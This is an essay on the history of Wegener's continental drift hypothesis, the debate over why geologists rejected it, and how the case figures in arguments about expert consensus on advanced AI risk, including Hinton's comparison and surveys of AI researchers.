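# Wegener's continental drift as a precedent in arguments about AI risk and expert consensus

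## Continental drift from Wegener's proposal to plate tectonics

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI sometimes cite the history of continental drift, because it is a well-documented case in which most of the relevant experts dismissed a man who was right about the main thing. Continental drift is the hypothesis that the continents once formed a single landmass and have since moved apart. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed it in 1912. Most geologists rejected it, and many in the United States did so with contempt. In the 1960s, some thirty years after Wegener's death, geologists came to accept that continents move. They did so as part of a new theory, plate tectonics, in which rigid plates carrying both continents and ocean floor move over the Earth's surface.

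### What geologists believed before Wegener

In the nineteenth century most geologists explained mountains by contraction. They thought that the Earth had begun hot and shrank as it cooled, so its crust wrinkled to fit a smaller interior. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes two versions of this theory, including one by the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess, who compared the Earth to a drying apple. He thought that parts of the original crust had collapsed to form ocean basins and that the remaining high ground collapsed later, so that land and sea changed places over time. This explained why marine sediments are found on dry land. To explain why fossils of very similar plants and animals are found in India, Africa and South America, Suess proposed that these lands had belonged to one great continent, parts of which had since sunk. Other geologists proposed narrower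 land bridges that had also sunk.

James Dwight Dana developed the American version of contraction theory. He held that continents and oceans had kept their places ever since the Earth solidified, a view geologists call permanence. He thought the pressure from contraction was greatest at the boundaries between them, which would explain why mountains such as the Appalachians run along the edge of a continent.

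By the early twentieth century, three findings had raised serious problems for the contraction theory. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found strata so tightly folded that, flattened out, they would extend hundreds of miles further, and no believable amount of cooling could shorten the crust by that much. Surveyors who measured gravity found that the extra mass of a mountain range is matched by a deficit of mass beneath it, because lighter crust floats on denser material, roughly as an iceberg floats in water. This balance is called isostasy. Physicists discovered that radioactive elements in rock give off heat, so scientists could no longer assume that the Earth was steadily cooling.

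Wegener's next step depended most on isostasy. If a continent is lighter than the material under it, it cannot sink to the depth of the ocean floor, and neither can a land bridge made of the same rock. Some connection between the lands was still necessary to explain the fossils, so Wegener proposed that the lands had once been side by side and had later moved apart.

### Wegener's case

Wegener presented the idea in January 1912, in a lecture to the Geological Association in Frankfurt, and published two papers on it that year. While recovering from a war wound, he expanded them into a short book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915). He revised the book three times, and translations of the 1922 edition brought the argument to readers abroad.

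The matching coastlines are the oldest part of the evidence for continental drift. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius remarked on the match between South America and Africa in 1596. Wegener noticed it in a colleague's new atlas around Christmas 1910, and saw that the continents fit together better at their underwater edges than at their present shorelines. He did not pursue the idea until the autumn of 1911, when he came across a compilation of the fossils that Brazil and West Africa share.

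Matching rocks make the fit between the continents harder to attribute to chance. *On the origin of continents* (2026), a history in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that when the continents are pushed together, South Africa's Karoo basin lines up with the Paraná basin in South America, and the Cape Fold Belt with the Sierra de la Ventana in Argentina, though neither match is perfect. It also reports that South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica have very similar sequences of sediment, laid down between roughly 350 and 150 million years ago.

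Wegener used fossils to argue that Africa and South America had once been joined and to date their separation. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how philosophers and historians have read the episode, the two continents shared many plants and animals in the Paleozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago. They shared far fewer after the Cretaceous, which ended 66 million years ago, as one would expect if a widening ocean had divided a single population. Wegener also cited some living animals, including earthworms, which are unlikely to have crossed an ocean.

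The traces of ice were probably Wegener's best evidence. Around 300 million years ago, glaciers left rubble and scratched bedrock in South Africa, South America, India and Australia. If those lands had been where they are now, ice would have covered a large part of the southern hemisphere and reached well into the tropics, while the northern continents were warm. Works in Progress points out that the oceans do not hold enough water for that much ice. On Wegener's reconstruction, the glaciated areas join into one, no larger than the area that ice sheets covered in the recent ice ages, around a south pole near the tip of Africa. Wegener and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, later plotted ancient deserts, jungles and ice sheets on the reassembled map. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, the resulting picture of past climates was simple and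 plausible.

In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, the philosophers Fano and Macchia try to estimate how far the evidence should have changed a geologist's view of drift in about 1930. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They judge that each of three kinds of evidence, from climate, fossils and rocks, had a probability of about 0.9 if the continents had drifted and about 0.1 if they had not. Each kind then multiplies the odds on drift by nine, and all three together multiply them by 729, provided that they are independent. A geologist who initially gave drift a one in a hundred chance would raise that to about 88 percent.

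The result depends heavily on those 0.1s, though. Many geologists of the time thought that land bridges explained the fossils well enough. Changing only the fossil value from 0.1 to 0.5 would leave the same geologist at about 60 percent.

Wegener also got a good deal wrong. He thought North America and Europe had separated within the last two or three million years, but the North Atlantic began to open in the Jurassic, more than 145 million years ago. Such a recent separation required fast drift, and he interpreted astronomical measurements as showing that Greenland was receding from Europe by about ten metres a year, which is at least a hundred times too fast. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were much too weak to move continents.

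Wegener was a professional scientist, though he is sometimes portrayed as an amateur whom nobody listened to. He had a doctorate in astronomy, had written an admired textbook on the thermodynamics of the atmosphere, and from 1924 held a chair of meteorology and geophysics at Graz in Austria. But he lacked training in geology, and when he gave the Frankfurt lecture he had been reading the geological literature seriously for only about four months.

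Geologists discussed Wegener's hypothesis at meetings in England, South Africa and New York, and some eminent ones took his side, including Reginald Daly at Harvard and Arthur Holmes in Britain. Alexander du Toit, a South African, went to South America in 1923 to check Wegener's comparisons across the Atlantic and added to them. Most geologists still rejected drift, for reasons that historians dispute. Wegener died in Greenland in November 1930, on the way back from a research station in the middle of the ice sheet.

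### The evidence that changed minds

Measurements of magnetism in rocks reopened the question. Cooling lava becomes weakly magnetized in the direction of the Earth's field at that moment, and by the 1950s physicists had instruments sensitive enough to measure this. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the angle at which a rock's magnetism dips gives the latitude where the rock formed, but not the longitude. If the field resembles that of a bar magnet, tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*, where *I* is the dip and *λ* the latitude. A dip of 49 degrees, for example, means a latitude of 30 degrees.

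P. M. S. Blackett's group in London concluded from such measurements that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years, or almost nine centimetres a year. S. K. Runcorn, who led a rival group, at first preferred the explanation that the pole had moved and the continents had not. If so, rocks from every continent should give the same path for the pole. Rocks from Europe and North America gave two paths, a consistent distance apart. The gap disappears if the continents are moved back together to close the Atlantic, and Runcorn came to accept drift.

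Most geologists did not accept his conclusion. Few of them knew the methods behind it, and it rested on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. Dan McKenzie, later one of the founders of plate tectonics, thought their caution was reasonable because long chains of reasoning seldom hold up in the earth sciences, where so many things can interfere.

The ocean floor provided much clearer evidence. Ships with echo sounders traced a system of underwater ridges some 60,000 kilometres long, and oceanographers found no sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous, although basins as old as the Earth would be expected to hold much older sediment. In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed an explanation that he called "geopoetry". In his account, the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, is solid rock hot enough to creep over long periods. Hot rock rises from it and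 makes new sea floor at the ridges, and the floor moves outward on both sides and sinks back down at the deep ocean trenches. The continents are carried along on the moving material. Robert Dietz, who worked on the same idea, named it sea-floor spreading.

The decisive test came from data that the US Navy had funded because of its interest in submarines. Magnetic surveys off the west coast of North America had found long parallel stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. Geophysicists also knew by then that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In 1963, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined these facts with Hess's idea. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian, did the same, but two journals rejected his letters. If new seafloor forms at a ridge and is magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field at the time, each reversal should leave a boundary in the rock on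 both sides of the ridge, and these boundaries should move outward as the seafloor spreads.

One can put numbers to this. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, a date that comes from lava flows on land. Suppose a ship finds the first boundary 35 kilometres from the crest of the ridge. The rate of spreading on that side is the distance divided by the age:

35 km ÷ 780,000 years = 3,500,000 cm ÷ 780,000 years ≈ 4.5 cm a year

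The two sides therefore separate at about 9 centimetres a year. The theory can be tested by using this rate to predict where boundaries further out should lie, but the rate alone is not a test, since any distance would have given one. Another reversal took place about 2.6 million years ago, so at the same speed its boundary should lie about 117 kilometres from the crest on each side. A theory of fixed ocean floors gives no reason to expect boundaries at those distances.

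Walter Pitman, at the Lamont Observatory in New York, found the pattern in a magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile's two halves were nearly mirror images. According to the historian William Glen, it overwhelmed the audience at the American Geophysical Union's meeting in April 1966. The sequence of reversals that geophysicists read from the sea floor also matched the sequences from dated lavas and sediment cores, which is hard to dismiss as coincidence.

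One Lamont scientist reportedly called the profile "too perfect" and attributed it to electrical currents in the mantle. A few others held that the Earth was expanding, which would also produce symmetrical stripes, so the stripes alone could not rule out expansion.

Sea-floor spreading passed a second test the same year. Where a ridge is broken into offset segments, a fault connects them. J. Tuzo Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, had worked out in 1965 that if new floor was moving away from both segments, the rock along the fault must slip in the direction opposite to what the offset suggests. Lynn Sykes checked earthquake records and reported in November 1966 that the slip matched Wilson's prediction.

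The last step was geometry. In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, treated the pieces of the Earth's surface as rigid caps on a sphere. By a theorem of Euler's, any movement of such a cap amounts to a rotation about some axis through the centre of the sphere. The speed at any point is then

*v* = *ωR* sin *θ*

where *ω* is the rate of rotation, *R* the radius of the Earth and *θ* the angle between the point and the axis. A plate that turns by half a degree in a million years moves about 5.6 centimetres a year at 90 degrees from its axis and half that at 30 degrees. So a few measurements on one part of a plate's boundary fix what geologists should find along the rest of it, and existing data on ridges and earthquakes fitted. The calculation works without any account of what drives the plates.

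Direct measurement of the drift came later, in the 1980s, when astronomers timed the arrival of signals from distant quasars at telescopes on different continents. They calculated from changes in these timings over the years that the continents were moving at 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year.

### What survived of Wegener's theory

Wegener's central claim, that the continents once formed a single landmass and then separated, is still accepted. The separation explains the fossils, the matching rocks and the signs of past glaciers in regions that are now warm. Oreskes writes that plate tectonics has largely confirmed the evidence that Wegener and du Toit collected.

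Geologists abandoned much of the rest of Wegener's theory. He thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor like ships through ice. In plate tectonics the ocean floor moves too, and what moves is the plate, which usually carries both continent and ocean floor. Geologists also rejected the forces he proposed and most of his dates and speeds. The physicist James Trefil mentions another discarded idea, that the average height of the continents increases over time. Fano and Macchia say that, strictly speaking, Wegener's theory is not correct. Wegener came closer to plate tectonics in one of his 1912 papers, where he suggested that the floor of the Atlantic keeps tearing open along its central ridge while hot material rises from below, but he later dropped the idea.

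The historian Robert Muir Wood denies that drift was an ancestor of plate tectonics. He traces the newer theory to seismology, spherical geometry and an older school that believed in a molten Earth. His denial seems too strong. As *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* objects, there is abundant evidence that Hess, Wilson and Vine had drift in mind when they did their work.

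### How fast opinion moved

Scientific opinion shifted very fast once the sea-floor results were out. The geologist Ursula Marvin dated the change among American scientists to the winter of 1966, before which most of them still believed in fixed continents. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, a meeting that brought geologists and geophysicists together helped persuade the American holdouts. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints a report from April 1967 in which geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet think it amounted to proof. By 1970, according to Works in Progress, acceptance was nearly total.

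A more recent count, in Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?*, covered 331 papers from two geology journals. In 29 percent of them the abstract implicitly endorsed plate tectonics, none rejected it, and the remaining 71 percent took no position. Once a question is settled, few people bother to argue for a theory that everyone around them already uses, which may explain why most of the abstracts took no position. A poll of geologists might give a different result from this count of papers.

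Geologists accepted plate tectonics within a few years, mostly by changing their minds. That was too little time for the process the physicist Max Planck described, in which a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In a 1988 study of when individual geologists accepted plate tectonics, Peter Messeri found that older geologists had adopted it sooner than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, which reviews research on Planck's remark, suggests that older scholars had safer jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox opinion.

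By contrast, the sociologist John Stewart had found that in the decades before 1960, the geologists who had published the most were the most hostile to drift. Both results can be true, since age and number of publications are different measures. But if long careers did make geologists resist drift in the 1930s, they do not seem to have stopped older geologists from accepting it once the evidence from the sea floor was in.

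## Why geologists rejected drift, according to historians

Historians disagree about why geologists rejected the idea of moving continents for forty years before accepting it within a few years in the 1960s. Geologists were wrong about the continents either way, but the case is a very different precedent if they ignored good evidence than if they correctly judged the evidence to be weak.

### The missing mechanism

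The usual explanation is that nobody knew of a physical mechanism strong enough to move a continent. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, argued that the evidence from rocks on land was as good when geologists rejected drift as when they later accepted it. In his view, they explained it away because they could not see how a continent could plough through a solid ocean floor. Gould recalled that when he was a graduate student at Columbia, his professor all but led the students in jeering a visiting Australian who believed in drift, then changed his mind two years later.

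Wegener had suggested two main forces to move the continents. The spinning Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge gives a floating continent a slight push away from the poles. He thought the pull of the Sun and Moon had moved the Americas west by holding the continents back a little while the Earth turned beneath them. Physicists calculated these forces and found them far too small. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued this forcefully in a 1924 textbook, and added that earthquake waves showed the mantle to be too stiff for continents to move through it. Fano and Macchia concede that he easily won the argument about Wegener's forces.

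The argument about stiffness was less secure. Some materials, such as pitch, are rigid under sudden stress but flow under slow stress. An earthquake wave passes in seconds, whereas drift takes millions of years. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, so the rock beneath it must be flowing slowly back into place. But that movement is vertical and has an obvious cause, and Wegener still needed a force to push continents sideways.

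Oreskes says it is false that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, since they spent the 1920s debating several. Reginald Daly thought that sediment piling up at a continent's edge upset its balance until the continent broke and slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that heat from radioactive elements builds up until the rock under the continents melts, allowing even weak forces to move them. Arthur Holmes proposed convection, a slow circulation of hot rock in the mantle that would drag the continents along. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause. Wegener listed six possible causes in the 1929 edition of his book. His biographer Mott Greene says in *Wegener, Alfred Lothar* that Wegener drily remarked that one or more of them might be right. Greene connects this indifference to causes with Max Planck's physics lectures,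 which Wegener had attended as a student.

Even Willem van der Gracht, a Dutch oil geologist who favoured drift, called the lack of a sufficient mechanism the most serious objection to it. The geology professor Allan Krill excerpts van der Gracht's 1928 paper in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011), a self-published and openly partisan history that is useful because it reprints so much of what the opponents wrote. So the mechanism did matter to geologists at the time, and Oreskes goes too far if she means that it did not.

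Still, the lack of a mechanism cannot have been the whole reason. Van der Gracht reminded his colleagues that geologists had once denied that great sheets of rock could slide over one another in the Alps. They had since accepted that the sheets had moved, though they understood the cause little better than before. When geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s, the evidence from the sea floor was new, but the mechanism on offer was Hess's revival of Holmes's convection. If drift had lacked only a plausible cause, Holmes ought to have won over far more geologists around 1930.

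### Three American commitments

Oreskes argues that in the United States, where the reaction was most bitter, drift clashed with three things geologists already believed.

One reason was that Wegener seemed to break a rule of method. T. C. Chamberlin, of the University of Chicago, had taught that geologists should test observations against several working hypotheses, to avoid becoming attached to one. Americans associated this approach with democracy and free debate. To them, Wegener seemed to start from a grand theory and then collect support for it, and the palaeontologist Edward Berry complained in 1928 that Wegener's method was not scientific.

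The record only partly supports Oreskes's account here. The English geologist Philip Lake had already written in 1922 that Wegener was "not seeking truth" but "advocating a cause", so Americans were not the only ones to make this complaint. Chamberlin's son Rollin, also a geologist at Chicago, published eighteen objections to drift. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite, thinks that Rollin was protecting his father's theory of how the Earth formed and cared much less about his father's method. Rollin's paper supports Giere's view. In it, Rollin objects that Wegener's hypothesis, unlike the elder Chamberlin's, was not part of a comprehensive geological philosophy.

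Another commitment was to a particular version of isostasy. George Airy and John Henry Pratt had offered different accounts of how a mountain range floats. Airy gave the crust the same density everywhere and supposed that mountains have deep roots. Pratt supposed that the crust reaches down to the same depth everywhere and stands higher where its rock is lighter. Take a plateau 3 kilometres high, with crust of density 2.7 and mantle of density 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. On Airy's account the root must extend below the normal base of the crust by

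3 km × 2.7 ÷ (3.3 − 2.7) = 13.5 km

In Pratt's model there is no root. With the base of the crust 100 kilometres below sea level, the rock under the plateau is about 3 percent less dense than normal (a ratio of 100/103). The column of rock weighs the same as its neighbours in both models, so both could give good results.

The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie chose Pratt's model, whose mathematics was simpler, and used it to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. In time their colleagues treated this success as proof of Pratt's version in particular. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's model does not allow. Fano and Macchia point out that this was a flawed reason to reject drift, because nobody had shown that the measurements did not fit Airy's model too. In his own paper on drift, Bowie granted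 that the theory did not oppose the principle of isostasy, although he thought parts of it were hard to reconcile with the principle.

Geologists' remaining commitment was to uniformitarianism, the principle that they should explain the past by what they can observe in the present. They used it to infer ancient climates, taking fossils of tropical animals as a sign of tropical latitudes. If continents had moved and altered the climate, those inferences seemed unreliable. Rollin Chamberlin reported a remark from a 1922 meeting that believers in drift must "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

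Gould pointed out in 1965 that uniformitarianism combines two separate claims. Science needs the laws of nature to stay constant, but not the Earth's geography, and drift contradicted only the claim about geography. Wegener himself relied heavily on the principle, since the maps of past climates he drew with Köppen depended on it.

Geologists still had to explain the fossils. In 1932 (1933 according to Oreskes), Bailey Willis of Stanford and Charles Schuchert of Yale proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had from time to time joined the continents and later sunk. Willis placed one between Brazil and West Africa, another between Africa and India, and a third between Vietnam and Australia, and Schuchert added links through Antarctica. The links would also have enclosed a cold southern ocean, which could explain the ice in South America and southern Africa. It could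 not explain the ice in India, so Willis supposed that India had been at a very high elevation.

Willis and Schuchert's isthmuses were an ad hoc assumption, added only to save a theory from awkward evidence. No trace of them existed apart from the fossils they were invented to explain, and they did not explain why rocks and mountain belts match across the Atlantic. Yet American geologists widely accepted them. The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) quotes a 1943 passage in which the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote that almost all palaeontologists thought their data opposed drift. He found it nearly unique in the history of science that people without special competence in a field should reject the verdict of those who had it.

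### Opinion outside the United States

Drift was better received in Europe, but critics there were still harsh. Smithsonian magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience* (2012) quotes German geologists who wrote of Wegener's "delirious ravings", and describes an audience member at a Royal Geographical Society meeting thanking the speaker for blowing the theory to bits. According to Greene, the idea appealed more to geographers and students of ancient climates than to geologists and geophysicists. It was also much more popular with geologists who worked in the southern hemisphere, where most of the glacial deposits and the matching rocks are.

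The standard account does not easily explain these differences, because geologists on every continent lacked a mechanism for drift. Van der Gracht thought that Europeans were more willing to believe in large horizontal movements because they had seen the evidence for them in the Alps. Schuchert preferred to think that Americans had long ago settled the question of whether continents were fixed, and that Europe had yet to catch up.

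American geologists' opposition to drift lasted a long time. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) reports a survey in which 22 percent of them had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 percent had by 1977.

### The New York symposium

Many histories treat a symposium in New York on 15 November 1926 as the moment when American geologists turned against Wegener. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists had added it to a general meeting, and it lasted one evening. Newman (1995) argues in *American Intransigence* that the symposium was not decisive and that the papers against Wegener were not cogent enough to justify rejecting drift. Americans had discussed the idea at length before 1926, and the volume that the association published in 1928 had much more influence than the symposium. Newman thinks the final blow came in 1932, when Willis and Schuchert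 set out their isthmian links in coordinated articles.

Accounts disagree about whether Wegener attended the symposium. NASA Earth Observatory describes him sitting and smoking while speakers insulted him, and Skeptic says he presented his ideas. Krill says that Wegener was absent and never visited North America, and that van der Gracht, who organised the symposium, translated a paper by Wegener for the published volume. Krill found no list of attendees, but Wegener was probably absent, since Greene's account of his life also mentions no trip to America.

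Van der Gracht also asked several Europeans who had probably not attended to write for the volume, hoping to make it more balanced. Judging by the abstracts that Krill reprints, seven of the fourteen authors opposed Wegener's hypothesis, five supported some form of drift and two were in between. These counts don't measure opinion in the profession, because of how van der Gracht chose the authors, but the book was less one-sided than its reputation suggests.

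The objections varied greatly in quality. Willis argued that if South America and Africa had separated, faulting would have spoiled the match between their coasts, so the good match showed that they had never moved. By that reasoning, either a good or a bad match would have counted against drift. Willis made a better point when he argued that the trailing edge of a moving continent ought to show signs of stretching. Chester Longwell of Yale showed that Australia fits neatly into the Arabian Sea, where nobody thought it had ever been. This was a fair warning against relying on matching coastlines, but Wegener also relied on matching rocks, and Longwell offered none for Australia.

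Schuchert made a more serious objection. He expected that if the continents had been joined, 50 to 75 percent of the fossil species in many marine faunas would be the same on both sides, but he found about 5 percent. He also called a belt of sedimentary rock in Brazil a "crushing blow" to Wegener because it seemed to have no continuation in Africa, but geologists later found the continuation.

### Whether rejection was reasonable

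Trefil thinks scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift", because both the data and the mechanism were poor. Critics said Wegener had misidentified some of his rocks, including supposed glacial deposits. With so many rock formations on each side of the Atlantic, a few were bound to match by chance. Sunken land bridges could account for the fossils. The coastlines might fit because the continents had moved once, when the planet was still molten, and had stayed put since.

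Trefil's best example is Greenland. Wegener's only direct evidence of movement was that expeditions at different dates had found different longitudes for the same part of the island, and the error in those measurements was larger than the movement he claimed. To find a longitude, an observer compares local time with the time at a reference point such as Greenwich. The Earth's surface at 75 degrees north turns through about 120 metres every second, so a clock error of one second shifts the result by that distance. The ten metres a year that Wegener claimed would add up to 400 metres in forty years, and a clock error of little more than three seconds would produce the same shift. Detecting the true movement, about two centimetres a year, would have required timing to within a hundredth of a second. Fano and Macchia repeat the story that Wegener died trying to verify the movement of Greenland,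 but Greene says that the plans for his last expedition do not mention drift.

Fano and Macchia reach the opposite conclusion to Trefil's. The factor of 729 that they derive from climate, fossils and rocks is only part of their calculation, which also includes evidence against drift. They begin with a probability of just 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, because the idea was so speculative. The fit of the coastlines multiplies the odds by only 2.25, since it might be chance. The lack of any direct evidence of movement divides them by 9, and the American success with Pratt's model multiplies them by 4/9:

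729 × 2.25 × 1/9 × 4/9 = 81

The probability of drift becomes 81 percent. They conclude that rejecting drift was not rational and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

A geologist who agreed with Trefil would dispute the inputs. If he raised the chance of finding such fossils without drift from 10 to 50 percent, and the chance of finding such matches between rocks without drift from 10 to 30 percent, the probability of drift would come out at about 22 percent. So the calculation cannot show that every reasonable geologist had to believe in drift. But 22 percent is high for an idea that would transform a whole science, and it would have justified a good deal of research.

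I think the best answer to Trefil is that geologists had good reason to doubt drift but not to refuse to look into it. Van der Gracht had asked his colleagues only to treat it as a serious possibility. According to Smithsonian magazine, older geologists kept warning newcomers for decades that an interest in drift would ruin their careers.

The opponents also applied a double standard. Longwell wrote that "we insist on testing this hypothesis with exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean discarding long-held theories. That policy is sound if those theories had earned their position, but nobody tested the isthmian links as severely. Schuchert quoted Daly's statement that Wegener had not shown why continents should move, but left out the sentences immediately after it, in which Daly proposed a cause. A reader who relied on Schuchert would have thought the lack of a mechanism was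 a bigger problem than it was. Krill prints the full passage.

### What follows for trust in experts

If Oreskes is right, American geologists were biased in that they judged drift partly by standards they had adopted for other reasons. An outsider would then have reason to give their verdict less weight, especially where the new idea threatened methods they had built their careers on. Oreskes does not conclude from this that experts in general should be distrusted. In Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, she says consensus emerges as scientific knowledge matures and criticises the "mythology" of the lone genius.

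If Trefil is right, the experts were right to be cautious but were unlucky. One in five hypotheses that deserve a probability of 20 percent should turn out to be true, and someone who always follows the experts on such hypotheses will still do better than someone who always bets against them.

The experts may also have been too divided for the case to count as a failure of expert consensus. The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, argues that no scientific claim has ever been overturned once at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community regarded it as fact. Glenn Branch (2024), reviewing the book, reports that Vickers does not count the belief in fixed continents as a counterexample because it met neither the 95 percent threshold nor the diversity requirement.

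Branch is uneasy about the diversity requirement, which Vickers never defines and which could be used to explain away inconvenient cases. Mario Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, also objects that scientists can reach agreement by following one another. The survey Pellegrini cites suggests that geologists did this even when they were right, since recent converts to plate tectonics knew no more of the new literature than the theory's fierce opponents did.

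It seems most accurate to say that experts worldwide were divided, since Holmes, du Toit and Daly all took Wegener's side. The bias that Oreskes describes is easier to see within the United States. Someone who consulted only the geologists at Yale in 1930 would have heard that the question was closed, but could have learned otherwise by writing to du Toit.

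## How the case is used in arguments about AI

No prominent text appears to use Wegener's case directly in an argument about AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who mention Wegener in discussions of AI are usually making a point about something else, such as neural networks or scientific method. People who argue that experts are too slow to recognise the danger tend to use other examples, such as the early science of global warming.

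### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known person to compare drift with anything in AI. Neural networks are systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a December 2024 interview with the Nobel organisation, published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that for a long time almost everybody in computer science had thought neural networks were nonsense, and that two childhood experiences had helped him carry on regardless. One was being the son of atheists at a Christian school, and the other was hearing, at about nine, a radio programme with his father talking about continental drift.

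Hinton called drift "the most similar thing I know" to what happened with neural networks. In his telling, geologists had plenty of evidence from rocks and fossils but dismissed it because they could not believe that the Earth had moved. Similarly, AI researchers knew that the brain, a network of neurons, learns to do complicated things, but most still insisted that knowledge had to be innate or consist of symbolic rules. He says they kept work on neural networks out of their journals.

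This is Gould's version of the history, in which closed-minded geologists rejected good evidence. Hinton leaves out the eminent geologists who took Wegener's side and the weakness of the forces Wegener proposed. He advises young researchers to hold on to an unusual idea until they find out why it is wrong, but adds that with most such ideas "you are wrong". This is sensible advice about what to work on, since a researcher who pursues ten unusual ideas and drops nine has mostly lost time, but it gives other people no reason to believe any of the ten in the meantime.

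Hinton also thinks that AI may threaten human existence, and he discusses this in the same interview without mentioning Wegener. I think his success with neural networks makes him more credible on part of the argument for this danger. People who worry about AI risk usually hold that AI will become more capable than humans, and that humans may then be unable to control it. Hinton bet for decades that learning systems would become very capable while most of his colleagues thought this hopeless, so his judgment about capability deserves some extra weight.

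Hinton's success with neural networks is much weaker evidence for his views on controlling AI. He argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. The success of neural networks at recognising images or writing text does not test this argument. For decades, Hinton was right about neural networks but assumed that superintelligence, AI much more intelligent than people, was a long way off. He now regrets not worrying sooner.

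He also does not present himself as a lone dissenter on AI risk. He says leading researchers almost all agree that AI will surpass human intelligence and disagree only about when. He calls it crazy to be certain either that all will be well or that AI will take over.

### Arguments that science is too slow

Drift has also come up in discussions of how scientists weigh evidence. One commenter on an internet forum asked whether someone using Bayes' theorem would have accepted drift before scientists did, given the many matches between South America and Africa, then wondered whether the question idealised the past. Fano and Macchia's calculation suggests that the theorem would not have ended the dispute, because the result depends so heavily on the inputs.

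Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, applies a similar idea to AI, but her example is the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By her estimate, a scientific consensus took about another eighty years to form. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is informative. Scientists likewise admit only certain kinds of evidence, so they reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but what they establish is solid enough for people with very different starting assumptions to accept.

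Cotra thinks that with AI, this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In her example, a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they did not want to risk having to work without AI.

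However, Cotra does not want governments to abandon scientific standards, because she expects that looser standards would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation. She hopes researchers can reach a consensus quickly, since rapid progress also gives them more to test. Her argument therefore supports faster research rather than trust in a particular contrarian. Van der Gracht similarly asked geologists to treat drift as a serious possibility.

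Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy come closer to the form of the Wegener argument in their book *Warnings* (2017). They discuss people whose warnings went unheeded before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraud, then people whose warnings are still unresolved. The second group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Placing him beside people who turned out to be right makes his warning look more credible, though Clarke and Eddy also offer questions for judging a warning on its merits. An important difference from Wegener's case is that most of their vindicated forecasters were specialists whom officials or regulators ignored, whereas most specialists rejected Wegener.

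### The argument in premises

Applied to AI risk, the argument from Wegener would go roughly like this:

1. Most of the relevant experts rejected continental drift, and they were wrong.
2. So a claim can be true even though most of the relevant experts reject it.
3. Most AI experts reject the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
4. So this claim may be true even though most AI experts reject it, and people should take it seriously.

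The history supports premise 1, at least for American geologists around 1930, and premise 2 follows from it. But "may be true" is a very weak conclusion, because the same reasoning applies to every claim that experts reject. The conclusion that "people should take it seriously" needs a further reason, such as evidence for the claim or the size of the harm if it is true.

Premise 3 has a more basic problem, which is that the surveys of AI experts do not support it.

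### What AI experts think

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About a tenth of the respondents worked on AI safety, but even if all of them agreed, excluding them would lower the figure only to about 75 percent.

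In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements, assuming everyone answered both. Someone can consistently think these risks are overstated and still want the people building AI to guard against them.

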